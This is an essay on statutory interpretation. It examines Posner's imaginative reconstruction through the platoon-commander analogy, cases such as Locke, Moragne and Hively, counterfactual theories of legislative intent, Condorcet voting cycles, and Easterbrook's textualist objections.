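The U.S. Army tries not to leave its officers in the position Posner described. Its basic manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0*, sets out an approach called mission command, in which commanders give orders that allow "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent." The commander's intent is a short statement, issued before an operation, of the operation's purpose and what the situation should be when it ends. In *Initiative and Intent*, a study of what such a statement should contain, Ryan (1997), an Army major, traced the need for initiative to the eighteenth century, when battles were becoming faster and more spread out and commanders had to let subordinates make more of the decisions.

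With such a statement, the platoon commander would have known a good deal before he reached the pillbox. If the company had to seize a bridge by dawn so that other units could cross, he would know that a long detour might ruin the plan. If it had to arrive strong enough to hold a ridge for two days, he would know to spare his men and go round. In an example close to Posner's from The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a commercial guide to the doctrine, a route becomes impassable, and subordinates who can see what is happening should be free to respond in a way that achieves the commander's intent.

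Legislators can do something similar by opening a statute with its purpose or telling courts to read it broadly. If the Lake Lamps Act had begun with a statement that it aimed to prevent collisions at night between craft of any kind, the judge would have less to imagine. But a commander writes for one operation and for officers he can train beforehand and correct afterwards, while the legislators of 1895 would have been writing for judges they would never meet. A commander also decides on his purpose alone, whereas legislators who voted for the same lamp requirement may have had different reasons, and may have been able to pass the Act only because they didn't have to state them.

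The idea is hard to put into practice even under the Army's better conditions. In the U.S. Army's news article about a revision of the manual, *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend admits that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere" because what they are told differs so much from what happens.

Posner's judge also differs from a subordinate under mission command, whose superior has told him in advance that he may use his own judgment, and within what limits. The judge usually has to infer both from the statute.

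### A clear order that is plainly a mistake

Posner tried his approach on a series of decided cases. He argued hardest about *United States v. Locke*, a U.S. Supreme Court case that did not involve a garbled message. A 1976 federal law required people with mining claims on public land to file papers every year "prior to December 31" or lose the claim. The Court said the filing system was meant to clear away stale claims and give land managers up-to-date information.

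The Locke family had claims on public land in Nevada. Their daughter asked the local office of the Bureau of Land Management when the papers were due, and an employee told her to file them in Reno "on or before December 31, 1980." The family filed on December 31, and the government declared the claims forfeited. In 1985 six of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld the forfeiture. They held that the statute required filing by December 30, and that missing the deadline by even one day forfeited the claims, whether or not the family had meant to abandon them.

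Posner admitted that the majority's reading was correct as English. But he thought it more than probable that Congress had made a drafting error and meant the end of the year, which is a natural and common deadline. Nobody had ever suggested a reason for setting the deadline a day earlier, and no interest group stood to gain from it. The same section of the Act distinguished claims located "prior to October 21, 1976" from claims located "after" that date, so, read literally, it left out any claim located on that day.

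The dissenting justices at the U.S. Supreme Court had found more evidence of careless drafting. One pointed out that another clause made no sense unless the reader changed "on" to "or." Another noted that in 1978 the Bureau itself had sent miners a pamphlet telling them to file "on or before December 31."

Posner changed his example to fit the case. The platoon commander now receives a clear order that is clearly wrong because of a transmission error, and he carries it out as received. Posner thought the majority had behaved like that officer.

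*Locke* involves a drafting slip rather than an unforeseen case, so reconstructing what Congress meant is fairly safe. But moving the deadline could weaken it. A fixed date is useful because it leaves no room for argument, and a court that moves it by a day may next hear from someone who missed the new date by an hour. Posner replied that Congress had chosen a firm deadline, so a claim filed on January 1 would be too late, but that the last day for filing was December 31 rather than December 30.

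Posner used the same reasoning to explain why he would still enforce the minimum age for a President. Relaxing it would undo the framers' choice of a fixed age, whereas accepting the Lockes' papers would leave Congress's choice of a fixed deadline in place.

### Filling a gap and moving a boundary

The Federal Employers' Liability Act makes railroads liable to workers injured through the "negligence" of the railroad's officers or other workers. It replaced the common-law rules, under which an employer sometimes had to pay for harm that an employee inflicted on purpose. Suppose one railroad worker deliberately hits another, and the common law would have made the railroad pay. Under a literal reading of the Act, the victim can recover nothing from the railroad, because a deliberate blow isn't negligent and the Act has taken away his common-law remedy.

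The Supreme Court had held that the Act covers such injuries, and Posner agreed. Congress had passed the Act to widen the railroads' liability, by abolishing several of their defences and giving workers a wider choice of courts. He saw no reason why Congress would have wanted to protect a worker from a careless colleague but not from a violent one. Nothing in the legislative history suggested that the unions had bargained this protection away to the railroads. So he read "negligence" to mean wrongful conduct in general. This case matches the seaplane much better than *Locke* does, since Congress may well never have thought about deliberate blows.

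*Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970) looks similar, but Posner reached the opposite conclusion. A longshoreman died aboard a ship docked in a Florida port, and his widow sued the shipowner, claiming that the ship was unseaworthy. If he had died on the high seas, she could have sued under the federal Death on the High Seas Act. If he had been a seaman, another federal statute would have helped her, and in the coastal waters of almost any other state she could have used state law. But Florida's wrongful death statute didn't cover unseaworthiness, so she was left with judge-made maritime law, which had never let survivors sue over a death. The Supreme Court changed that law in her favour, partly because Congress had already allowed such suits on the high seas.

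Posner objected that the Court had in effect deleted the word "High" from the title of the Act. Congress had legislated for one class of accidents, and he saw no evidence that it had left out the others unintentionally. He also worried about the effect on future bills, because a legislator who wants liability for one activity, but not for all, may vote against a limited statute if courts are likely to use it as a model for a general rule. Posner thought that fear of free-wheeling interpretation had already helped to defeat the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes.

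He also thought the justices knew too little about accident law. They treated the wrongful-death statutes as obviously good policy, even though the law on workplace accidents had generally moved from lawsuits to workers' compensation. A shipowner can also be liable for an unseaworthy ship without having been careless. The widow had already lost a claim under Florida negligence law because she couldn't prove the owner was at fault.

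The criticism of policy is fair, but the charge of rewriting the Act is harder to sustain. The Court was changing judge-made law, which Posner himself says judges may revise. It treated the Act as evidence of Congress's general view of such suits and did not claim that the Act covered Florida's docks. Posner recognized this objection and replied that the decision was also hard to defend as common-law reasoning. He argued only that the justices lacked a sufficient reason to overturn the old rule, not that *Moragne* was wrong.

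### The sentence-reduction deadline

Posner added a case in which he would follow the words even though many judges had not. Before 1985, Rule 35(b) of the federal rules of criminal procedure allowed a court to reduce a sentence "within 120 days after the sentence is imposed," or after it became final on appeal. A number of courts held that the prisoner only had to ask within 120 days, and that the judge could then take a reasonable time to decide. They worried that prisoners would otherwise lose their chance because a judge was slow.

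Posner thought their concern was understandable but that the reading flatly contradicted the rule. The literal deadline had a sensible purpose, because some judges missed it while waiting to see how the prisoner behaved, and considering his behaviour in prison was the Parole Commission's job. Posner asked how the drafters could have been clearer if they did want to impose a deadline on the judge. They might have added "And we really mean it," but then judges would have wondered whether the drafters meant the rules that lacked that phrase.

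He thought the drafters might have wanted the deadline, though he did not claim to know that they did. He considered that possibility enough reason for a prudent judge to follow the words and let the people responsible for the rule change it, as they later did.

Posner distinguishes the cases on the ground that *Locke* and the railroad case called for correction of a "minor and fairly obvious oversight," while the *Moragne* Court was making new law. When a text was as clear as Rule 35(b), he followed the words once he could find a rational purpose for reading them literally. He found no such purpose in *Locke* or the railroad case. Hand was right in *Cabell v. Markham* by that test, because the 1917 cutoff served no evident purpose in the next war.

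The test is useful, but it depends on whether a judge can think of a good reason for what the legislators wrote, rather than on what they would have wanted. Inventive judges can think of reasons for almost anything. Someone could defend the December 30 deadline as a way to spare government clerks a rush on New Year's Eve. That is a poor reason, but a judge who wanted to enforce the deadline might call it rational.

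The test also has little to do with the platoon commander. Posner's lesson from the pillbox was that a subordinate in doubt must not halt. Yet in the sentencing case he told the judge to keep to the words because she was in doubt about the drafters' wishes, which is much closer to Hand's advice to stop when in doubt. If the pilot's lawyer can show a sensible reason for confining the Lake Lamps Act to boats, such as giving the lake warden a rule he can apply at a glance, Posner's treatment of Rule 35(b) favours the pilot. The prosecutor would rely on the railroad case and say that nobody who feared collisions would have cared whether the craft had wings. Posner's examples don't settle which comparison is better.

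### Consequences, and then updating

Posner conceded in the lecture that he could give examples of his inquiry but couldn't describe it precisely. He also thought that only the test of time could show that a judge had decided a hard case correctly. A judge who believes that later results will show whether she was right has some reason to consider likely results when she decides.

Posner recommended roughly this in *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990). *Judge Richard Posner's Jurisprudence*, a critical review of the book by Summers (1991), quotes him as suggesting that "maybe the best thing" is to estimate whether giving the person who invokes a statute what he wants will have good consequences. Those consequences include the damage to communication between legislature and court when judges apply statutes unpredictably. Posner still kept a place for imaginative reconstruction, his old method.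 If a judge can use it to discern what the legislators meant or aimed at, then normally "that will be the end of the case."

Posner's position changed mainly on what a judge should do when reconstruction fails. By 1990 he wanted her to choose the reading with the better consequences, not the one that best fitted the legislators' own idea of what was reasonable. Summers thought this gave too little weight to the ordinary meaning of the words. He argued that legislators vote on the words and citizens rely on them, and that judges who keep to them have less room to substitute their own politics. His criticism is strongest when the judge can't tell what the legislators wanted, because Posner no longer tells her to follow their idea of what was reasonable, and she has only her own estimate of the consequences to go on.

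Posner went much further in 2017. Kimberly Hively, a part-time teacher at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, said the college had refused her full-time work and then failed to renew her contract because she was a lesbian. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of "sex" but doesn't mention sexual orientation. The full appeals court in Chicago, on which Posner sat, ruled eight to three that the Act covered her claim, as the ABA Journal's *Title VII protects gay workers, 7th Circuit rules* reported.

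In the Seventh Circuit's *Hively v. Ivy Tech*, Posner joined the majority but wrote separately, distinguishing three kinds of interpretation. A judge may look for the meaning the legislators intended. She may apply an intention they didn't express, as when she lets an ambulance into a park that is closed to vehicles. Or she may give an old statute a new meaning that suits present needs, which he called "judicial interpretive updating." He thought Hively's case called for this last kind.

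Posner was almost certain that the legislators of 1964 had not been thinking about homosexuality when they banned sex discrimination. If so, they had not foreseen the case, and the judge Posner described in his 1986 lecture would have asked what they would have wanted. Posner answered that question but declined to follow the answer. He wrote that the judges were imposing on the Act a meaning that the Congress of 1964 "would not have accepted," and that they should not pretend to be "the obedient servants of the 88th Congress."

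Under Posner's 1990 account, a successful reconstruction would normally have settled the case. In *Hively* he thought he knew what the enacting legislators would have said, but he did not treat that as settling the case. He had therefore given up the platoon analogy's premise that legislators are the judge's superiors, at least where a statute is old. He wanted to keep statutes from becoming obsolete without leaving Congress the whole burden of updating them. In 1986 he had criticised Calabresi's proposal because "obsolescence" was too vague and a liberal judge could honestly believe that only illiberal statutes become obsolete.

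His treatment of the Sherman Act changed in the same way. In the 1986 lecture he defended judges who read the Act in light of modern economics, arguing that they were completing work Congress had begun and serving at least some of its purposes. But he said judges couldn't treat the Act as repealed, even if economists came to believe that monopolies were good for consumers. In *Hively* he used the Act as an example of judges rewriting a statute to meet modern needs.

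Posner could have reached Hively's result without giving up the analogy. In 1986 he had discussed what he called "intention about intention," using the example of a 1910 federal law against transporting women across state lines for an "immoral practice." The legislators had their own ideas of immorality, but they may have wanted courts to apply those of later times. A judge could similarly argue that the Congress of 1964 may have wanted courts to apply later ideas of sex discrimination. But Posner had warned that there is seldom good evidence of what legislators wanted done about changes they didn't expect. Without such evidence, a judge can attribute almost any modern opinion to them.

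Other judges in the majority reached the same result without this reasoning. Judge Joel Flaum argued that an employer can't take account of a person's homosexuality without taking account of that person's sex, so the words of the Act already covered Hively. But according to *Hively v. Ivy Tech Community College* (2018), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, Judge Diane Sykes treated Posner's opinion and the main majority opinion as much the same in her dissent.

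*Hively's Self-Induced Blindness* (2017), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, criticizes the opinions for offering an updating approach "that lacks limits." Posner did state one limit, that many years must pass before judges update a statute, but he didn't say how many years or how much opinion has to change in the meantime. He had been blunter three months before the decision, at a conference of law teachers. According to Blackman (2017), in *Judge Posner's Judicial Interpretive Updating*, he said there that courts should pick "whatever is the most sensible interpretation" of a statute.

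Posner's candour in *Hively* answers the old worry that a judge will imagine legislators who happen to agree with her. He said that the new meaning came from the judges, so critics could challenge the judges directly instead of arguing about the private thoughts of the legislators who voted in 1964. But he could no longer say that he was carrying out anyone's order. In terms of his analogy, he was like a platoon commander who has heard and understood the whole message but decided that the company commander's plan is out of date.

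## What it means to say what a legislature would have decided

In *Hively*, Posner was confident that the Congress of 1964 would have rejected the meaning he gave its statute. Congress never voted on that meaning, so if his claim is true, something other than a vote must make it true. The same applies to any claim about what the legislature of 1895 would have done with a seaplane.

A claim about what a legislature would have decided is a counterfactual, because it says what would have happened if the facts had been different. Lawyers use counterfactuals every day. Canale and Tuzet, in *Legislative Intentions and Counterfactuals*, give the example of a witness who would have seen the murderer if the murderer had entered the room while the witness was there. They also discuss a pair of counterfactuals that the logician W. V. Quine made famous, "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet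 would have been Italian" and "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French." Each sounds true on its own, but if Bizet had been Italian and Verdi French, they would not have been compatriots.

A legislature's silence can also support opposite claims about what it would have decided. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit under the will of the grandfather he had murdered for the inheritance. Judge Earl admitted that the statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the property. But if the legislators had thought of such a case, he wrote, "it cannot be doubted that they would have provided for it." Canale and Tuzet point out that silence alone is equally consistent with the claim that the legislators would have let a murderer inherit. Earl was almost certainly right, but he needed more than the silence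 to show it. He cited an old maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong, which Canale and Tuzet treat as evidence of what the legislators would have done.

### The closest possible situations

The American philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals around 1970. On this account, the sentence "if the legislators had considered the case, they would have chosen X" is true if they choose X in every situation where they consider the case and everything else differs as little as possible from what really happened. Situations where they are also drunk, bribed, or members of another party are excluded because they differ more than necessary.

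On this account Earl's claim holds up. It is hard to imagine the New York legislators voting to reward a murderer, however the question had reached them. The Bizet and Verdi example is different, because a world where both were French is no further from ours than one where both were Italian. Lewis held that in such a tie neither sentence is true, and we can say only what *might* have been. Stalnaker called both sentences indeterminate. On either view, a judge who faces a tie can't say that the legislature *would* have fined the pilot.

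When a judge acts on the likelier answer, perhaps the legislators would definitely have fined the pilot and she therefore has only weak evidence of a settled answer. Or perhaps they would have fined him in six out of ten of the closest situations, in which case better evidence would only confirm that they could have gone either way.

The word "closest" is hard to apply here. Lewis thought that we normally keep history as it was until just before the imagined change, and then change as little as we can. The smallest change that puts seaplanes before the legislature of 1895 may be that one member asks whether a flying machine that came down on the lake would need a lamp, and the others dismiss the question and move on. They would have considered the case, in a sense, without deciding it. The judge wants to know what they would have decided if they had taken the question seriously, so she has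 to imagine telling them what a seaplane is. She must choose how much to tell them, and their answer may depend on that choice.

### Women voters and jury lists

This problem came up in cases after August 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment barred the states from denying women the vote. Many states drew their jurors from the voters, under statutes that legislatures had passed when only men could vote. Courts had to decide whether women could now be jurors.

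A Pennsylvania trial court threw out a murder indictment because a woman had sat on the grand jury. An act of 1867 required officials to choose jurors "from the whole qualified electors" of each county. Schaffer (1921), writing for the state's supreme court in *Commonwealth v. Maxwell*, reinstated the indictment. He held that a statute written in general terms applies to anyone who later comes within those terms, so women became eligible for jury service when they became electors.

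In *Commonwealth v. Welosky*, Chief Justice Rugg (1931) reached the opposite result in Massachusetts. Genevieve Welosky, on trial for keeping liquor for sale, objected that there were no women on the jury lists. The statute made any "person qualified to vote" for the state legislature liable for jury service. Rugg accepted that "person" could include a woman, but he found it "unthinkable" that the statute's framers meant to include women, since "no one contemplated the possibility" that women would vote.

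In Illinois, jury commissioners struck a voter named Fyfe off the Cook County jury list because she was a woman. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld their decision in *People ex rel. Fyfe v. Barnett* (1926). The judges asked what "electors" had meant to the people who used the word, and concluded that it meant men. They expressly declined to ask what the legislators would have done if they had thought of such a case. The court later reaffirmed the ruling (Illinois Supreme Court, 1930). According to Illinois Courts, the state judiciary's website, the legislature did not admit women to juries until 1937, and Cook County then refused to implement the new law.

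None of these courts asked directly what the legislature would have decided, but a judge could frame that question about the Pennsylvania legislators of 1867 in at least three ways. One is to imagine that they held the same opinions about women as most men of 1867 and learned only one new fact, that women would one day vote. Those legislators would probably have kept women off juries.

She could also correct the legislators' factual mistakes without changing their values. Some of them may have thought that women had too little education to follow a trial. Rugg wrote that colleges had long been open to women, and that Americans generally recognised woman as man's equal "intellectually, morally, socially." Learning this would persuade a legislator who objected only to women's lack of schooling, but not one who thought that women belonged at home however well educated they were.

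Or the judge could imagine telling the legislators everything she knows. Posner seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that a creative judge imagines what another person would choose if he also had her knowledge. A judge in 1931 could then tell them how women had performed on Pennsylvania's juries over the past ten years. But much of what she believes about women is opinion, and a legislator who accepted all of it would hardly think like a man of 1867, so she would be consulting herself.

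A judge asking what a legislature would have decided should usually correct its factual mistakes and keep its values. People who give instructions normally want them carried out in the world as it is, and the judge is supposed to follow the legislature's priorities instead of her own. But facts and values are not always easy to separate. The claim that women are unsuited to hearing evidence of crime sounds factual, yet a legislator might have kept believing it no matter what anyone showed him.

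Massachusetts history posed a problem for Rugg's argument. The state had once limited the vote to men who owned property or paid taxes, and it removed the last of these limits in 1891. Each time more men gained the vote, they became liable for jury service without any change to the jury statute. Rugg replied that the new voters had been more members of the same class, whereas women were "an entirely new class of human beings."

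Welosky also relied on *Neal v. Delaware*, an earlier U.S. Supreme Court case about a statute that made all persons qualified to vote liable for jury service. The Court had said that the Fifteenth Amendment, by giving black men the vote, enlarged the statute to include them. Legislators who wrote for an all-white electorate would probably not have chosen to include black men either. Rugg answered that "person" could hardly mean only some of the men who could vote. He thus relied on the word's meaning to include black men but on the framers' expectations to exclude women.

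Rugg's claim that nobody had contemplated women voters was also weak, because the Massachusetts legislature had re-enacted the jury statute in December 1920, four months after the amendment took effect and eighteen months after ratifying it. He conceded those dates but argued that the members had not been thinking about juries, since they had revised the voting laws for women but left the jury lists alone, made no exemptions for women who ought not to serve, and done nothing about the crowded courthouses. This is good evidence about the legislators of 1920 but little evidence of what the original framers would have wanted once women could vote.

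### Intentions about how later judges should read a statute

Posner discussed these cases in his 1986 lecture. He agreed that the legislators had not intended women to be jurors, but doubted that they had intended this to hold indefinitely. He thought they probably cared little about the sex of jurors and assumed that anyone fit to vote was fit to serve. If so, they would have accepted women jurors as soon as women could vote. He called the argument "no more than plausible."

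This is again the problem of intention about intention, which is easier to see in his example of the Mann Act, the 1910 law on crossing state lines for an "immoral practice." Imagine that in 1987 a man drives his girlfriend from Philadelphia to Atlantic City for the weekend. Most members of the Congress of 1910 would have called the trip immoral. But they might also have wanted a judge in 1987 to apply the morals of her own day instead of theirs, in which case she should let the man go.

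Posner gave a reason to think Congress would have wanted this. The Act's main purpose was to back up the states' own regulation of sex and the family, so its prohibitions should change as that regulation changed. He added that this was only an argument.

Legislators rarely think about the distant future, so a judge who asks what they wanted later judges to do must usually also ask what they would have wanted if they had considered the question. The judge again has to decide what to hold fixed. For example, a congressman who expected morals to grow stricter might gladly have left the question to his grandchildren's generation, but he might have refused if he had known that morals would loosen.

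### A hundred legislators and three options

Even if each member of a real legislature has a clear view about seaplanes, the legislature may have no collective view. The French mathematician Condorcet discovered why in the eighteenth century.

Suppose the legislature of 1895 had a hundred members and three options: extend the Lake Lamps Act to seaplanes on the same terms as boats, leave seaplanes uncovered, or cover them but cap the fine at one dollar. Thirty-five members most want the full rule, and they prefer no rule to the cap because they think a one-dollar fine would stop people from taking the law seriously. Thirty-three most want no rule but prefer the cap to the full rule. The other thirty-two most want the cap but prefer the full rule to no rule.

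| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Extend | Refuse | Cap |
| 33 | Refuse | Cap | Extend |
| 32 | Cap | Extend | Refuse |

When the options are put to a vote two at a time, extending beats refusing by 67 to 33, refusing beats the cap by 68 to 32, and the cap beats extending by 65 to 35. Whichever option the legislature chose, about two-thirds of its members would have preferred the same alternative.

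The result therefore depends on the order of the votes. If the members first choose between extending and refusing, extending wins but then loses to the cap. If they start with refusing and the cap, refusing wins but then loses to extending. And if they start with the cap and extending, the cap wins but then loses to refusing, so the pilot owes nothing.

A judge might appeal to legislative rules, since American legislatures usually vote on amendments before the bill as a whole. If the bill extended the Act and a member proposed the cap as an amendment, the amendment would pass and the amended bill would fail. But the thirty-two members who liked the cap best might foresee this and vote against it. The amendment would then fail by 67 to 33, and the full extension would pass by the same margin. To say what the legislature would have decided, the judge would need to know its procedure, who would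 have proposed what, and how strategically the members would have voted.

The judge can avoid the cycle by comparing only the two orders open to her. The Act sets the fine at ten dollars, so she must either impose it or let the pilot go, and 67 of the hundred members would prefer the fine. But she is then asking which order most members would have preferred, not what they would have enacted. That may be the better question for a judge, and it is closer to the platoon commander's question about what his superior would have wanted him to do. It still leaves out the preference of 65 members for a one-dollar fine over a ten-dollar one.

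Cycles arise only when members' rankings conflict in this way, and often the rankings don't. Posner accepted that work on voting and interest groups had made it harder to attribute a single purpose to a legislature, but he thought people could take this doubt too far. He argued that a document can show one purpose even if the people who approved it had various motives. All hundred members may have wanted fewer collisions on the lake, but that shared purpose doesn't tell the judge which of the three options they would have chosen.

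Some philosophers think that a group can have intentions of its own, apart from those of its members. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* calls it a natural and attractive option to say that parliaments have such intentions and that these determine what statutes mean. Even if that is right, a parliament forms its intentions through its procedures, so it will have no intention about a case it never considered through them.

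### Philosophers who doubt legislative intent, and philosophers who defend it

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher who made *Riggs* famous, observed that the New York legislators probably hadn't had murderers in mind, so they had no intention either way. He thought the court had read the statute to fit, as closely as possible, the principles of justice that the rest of the law assumed. But Canale and Tuzet argue that the legislators' counterfactual intention settled the case, and that the maxim about wrongdoers only supported it. If there were proof that the legislators had disliked the maxim and would have let Palmer inherit, Earl's argument would fail on Canale and Tuzet's reading, but on Dworkin's the maxim could still have kept Palmer from inheriting.

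Dworkin also imagined a judge called Hermes, who tries to follow what was in the legislators' minds. Hermes has to decide whose minds count and how to combine them. He also has to choose between legislators' hopes and their expectations, because a legislator may hope that courts will read a statute one way but expect them to read it another. The same problems arise when a judge imagines how legislators would have voted. A member who had considered seaplanes might have hoped to protect the airmail but expected judges to fine the pilots.

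Another difficulty is how general an intention the judge should look for. Canale and Tuzet give the example of the Fourteenth Amendment, whose framers promised everyone the equal protection of the laws but believed that racial segregation was consistent with it. A judge deciding what they wanted for schools would get one answer from their commitment to equality and another from their belief about segregation. Andrei Marmor, a legal philosopher who defends a version of intentionalism, distinguishes the intentions expressed in a law's language, the further purposes its makers had, and their intentions about how it should apply. In the seaplane case, the legislature had the first two, but the judge has to invent the third and could start from either of the others.

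Natalie Stoljar criticizes the counterfactual itself. Actual intentions are often half-formed, conflicting or impossible to discover, so people who believe in following them turn to the intentions an author would have had in better conditions. But she argues that counterfactuals are vague, which creates a serious risk that there will be no definite answer. She is right about the risk, though it varies from case to case. Quine thought there was no sharp boundary between respectable counterfactuals and wild ones, only better and worse. Palmer's case is near the respectable end of that range, and the seaplane is much further toward the wild end.

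Several defences of legislative intent do not help with unforeseen cases. In *Fancy Theories of Interpretation Aren't*, Alexander attacks scholars who deny that legislatures have intentions and then read statutes as if some ideal lawmaker had written them. He points out that they rely on intention even to identify which marks on the page are the statute and what language it is in. If legislators can intend that much, he asks, why can't they intend something about substance too? This is a strong reply to those who deny that legislative intent exists. But the intent Alexander defends is what the legislature actually determined, and the legislature of 1895 determined nothing about seaplanes. He also allows that a statute may fail to be meaningful because of "inconsistent or nonaggregable intentions," and says that other rules should then apply. The hundred members with their three options are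 such a case.

Richard Ekins, in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), argues that a legislature chooses a complex plan, and that this plan, rather than the purposes behind it, has authority. A judge may consider the purposes to work out what the plan is and what it implies, but she may not choose her own means of achieving them. This explains well why the wish to prevent collisions doesn't justify requiring a second lamp at the stern. Because the argument defends a choice the legislature actually made, it gives the judge a reason to follow the plan of 1895 if that plan already implies an answer for seaplanes. If it doesn't, the argument gives her no reason to follow a plan that the legislators would have chosen on another day.

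Some cases that seem to call for imagination don't need it. Levenbook, in *Beyond Legislative Intent*, discusses a Canadian by-law that required drug shops to be "closed at 10 p.m." every day. The owners of one shop closed at ten and reopened a few minutes later, and a court held that they had broken the by-law. Levenbook argues that ordinary norms of language, not anyone's intention, supplied the unstated words "until morning." If so, the court didn't need to imagine what the lawmakers would have decided. But she leaves aside cases where a court has to repair the law, and accepts that fidelity to the legislature's perceived intention might be one reason for the court's choice in those cases.

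### When the question has an answer

A judge can say what a legislature would have decided when every sensible way of filling in the details gives the same result. In Palmer's case, it doesn't matter whether we imagine the New York legislators keeping their old opinions or learning new facts, or in what order they vote, because hardly any of them would have let a man inherit by murder. They might well have disagreed about an heir who killed his aunt by careless driving, but the court didn't have to decide such a case.

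In the jury cases, the question of what the legislature would have decided can mean several things, and the answers differ. The legislators of 1867 would probably have excluded women if they had kept all their opinions, but might have admitted them if they had known more or had been asked only to tie jury service to the vote. To choose among these versions of the question, a judge needs a view about why the legislators' wishes should bind her, because more research into 1867 won't settle which one to ask.

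Sometimes there is no answer to what a legislature would have decided. The closest situations may be tied, as they are for Bizet and Verdi, or the members' preferences may run in a circle with nothing to fix the order of the votes. Even a judge who had read every member's diary couldn't find an answer in these cases. Real judges have much less to go on, so when they can't find an answer, they often can't tell whether there is one.

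## The objection that only the enacted words are law

Suppose a judge could prove that the legislature of 1895 would have voted ninety to ten to require lamps on seaplanes. A textualist would still object that the legislature never did so. This objection applies even if the judge is certainly right about how the legislature would have voted.

Easterbrook made the best-known version of the argument in *Statutes' Domains* (1983), which appeared in the same volume of the *University of Chicago Law Review* as the article in which Posner named imaginative reconstruction. Easterbrook was then a law professor and later joined Posner on the appeals court in Chicago. He began by asking when a court interprets a statute and when it instead holds the statute inapplicable. The distinction can change how a judge approaches a case, even though, as *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives* points out,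 a litigant who relies on a statute and loses gets nothing either way. A judge who assumes that the Lake Lamps Act must cover the seaplane somehow will search it for an answer, but a judge who first asks whether the Act reaches seaplanes at all may find that she has nothing to interpret.

Easterbrook argued that only a text that has gone through the full legislative process is law. Legislators arrive at that text by bargaining, and judges can't reliably tell what they would have done about matters it doesn't cover. He concluded that a faithful agent should not go beyond the text. Posner disputed each step, though he accepted much of the argument about bargaining.

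### Votes that never took place

A bill becomes federal law only if both houses of Congress pass the same text during the same Congress and the President signs it, or two-thirds of each house vote to override his veto. Easterbrook (2010), in *Judges as Honest Agents*, concludes that an opinion poll of legislators isn't law, even if a judge is sure that the poll is accurate. He thinks the same principle explains why federal judges hold office for life. In return for tenure they promise to carry out statutes, and tenure protects them when they stay loyal to rules that the public no longer likes.

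In the 1983 article he put more weight on the limited term of each Congress. A Congress lasts two years, and the problems it doesn't address pass to a new Congress whose members have new instructions from the voters. A judge who settles a new problem as the old Congress would have settled it lets that Congress keep legislating after its term has ended.

Posner replied that the framers of the Constitution worried about legislative excess but didn't make each statute expire with the Congress that passed it, so someone has to work out how a statute applies to later events. He also thought Easterbrook was inconsistent, because Easterbrook was willing to let judges make new rules under broad statutes such as the Sherman Act, and Congress doesn't vote on those rules either.

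The argument from enactment is very strong against a judge who contradicts the text. Congress voted for the date October 6, 1917, and neither house voted on Hand's reasons for ignoring it in *Cabell*. But the argument does much less to settle whether "boat" includes an aircraft that floats, because the legislature never voted on that question. Whichever answer the judge gives, she applies enacted words but chooses between their possible meanings for a reason that nobody enacted. Textualists need a further argument to show that the legislators' probable wishes are a worse reason than, say, a dictionary definition.

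### What the other side got in return

Legislators rarely vote on one question at a time. Suppose that sixty of the hundred members in 1895 would have supported lamps on seaplanes, but a member attaches a plan for a road across a marsh to the lamp bill. If fifteen of the sixty vote against the bill because of the road, and the road wins over none of the other forty, the bill gets forty-five votes and fails. A judge who knew only what every member thought about lamps on seaplanes would wrongly predict that the bill would pass.

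Easterbrook's real example is a bankruptcy bill that Congress passed in 2005. A clause about abortion held the bill up for years and almost defeated it.

Bargaining also affects how far a judge should extend a statute that did pass. Extending it to seaplanes might give the lake-town members more than they won and the city members nothing in exchange.

Posner accepts much of this, and his own method requires judges to follow any compromise they can see. When the record shows no compromise, Easterbrook still treats the words as the limit of the deal, while Posner wants some evidence that there was a deal. He found no sign of one in the railroad case, where a literal reading would have given the railroads an immunity they hadn't bargained for.

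So a judge who applies only the enacted words can also give one side a victory it didn't earn. The bargain argument is most convincing for a statute that the legislators fought over line by line. It is weaker for an unforeseen case, since the city members can't have demanded an exemption for a machine they had never heard of. They could still have insisted on a narrow Act because they distrusted regulation in general, and the record might not show it.

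### Guesses that nobody can check

Easterbrook thinks judges know their own preferences well but are poor at knowing what legislators can enact. When a judge is confident that Congress would do something, he thinks she means that she would like it done. Reading the record more closely may not help. In a talk to the Federalist Society, Easterbrook (1994) argued that judges hear in legislative debates "what we prefer to hear," and that their preferences differ widely. He offered this as a caution about legislative history, not a reason to ban it.

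His favourite example of a bad prediction comes from *Illinois Brick* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that only direct buyers can sue under the federal antitrust laws. If steelmakers fix prices, carmakers can sue them, but people who buy cars can't. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, predicted that Congress would soon let indirect buyers sue. Thirty-three years later, Congress still hadn't done so, despite persistent proposals.

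This is weak evidence against reconstruction, because Brennan was predicting what a future Congress would manage to pass, while Posner's judge asks what an earlier one would have wanted. Easterbrook himself observes that a legislature may leave a rule alone because of procedural obstacles rather than because it agrees with it.

*Logan v. United States*, which Easterbrook decided for the Chicago court, is a closer test. A federal law lengthens some sentences for people with earlier convictions, but it doesn't count a conviction if the offender "has had civil rights restored." Wisconsin takes away the right to vote and serve on juries from felons, but not from people convicted of misdemeanours. Logan had only misdemeanours of the relevant kind, so he had never lost these rights and nobody could restore them. The literal text could therefore treat him more harshly than a felon whose rights had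 been restored. In an earlier case, an appeals court in Boston had thought that Congress couldn't have considered this problem, and was confident that Congress would have treated the two groups alike. Easterbrook kept to the literal meaning, and the Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 2007.

Easterbrook found possible evidence against the Boston court's guess in a neighbouring provision on domestic violence. Congress used almost the same words there but made clear that the clause on restoring rights doesn't help people who never lost them. So when Congress did consider such people, it chose the opposite of what the Boston judges had imagined. But Congress added that provision in 1996, ten years after the clause in *Logan*, and it had a particular reason to be strict about domestic violence. Easterbrook insists elsewhere that different Congresses make different choices, so he can't rely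 on the later Congress's choice to show what the earlier one would have done.

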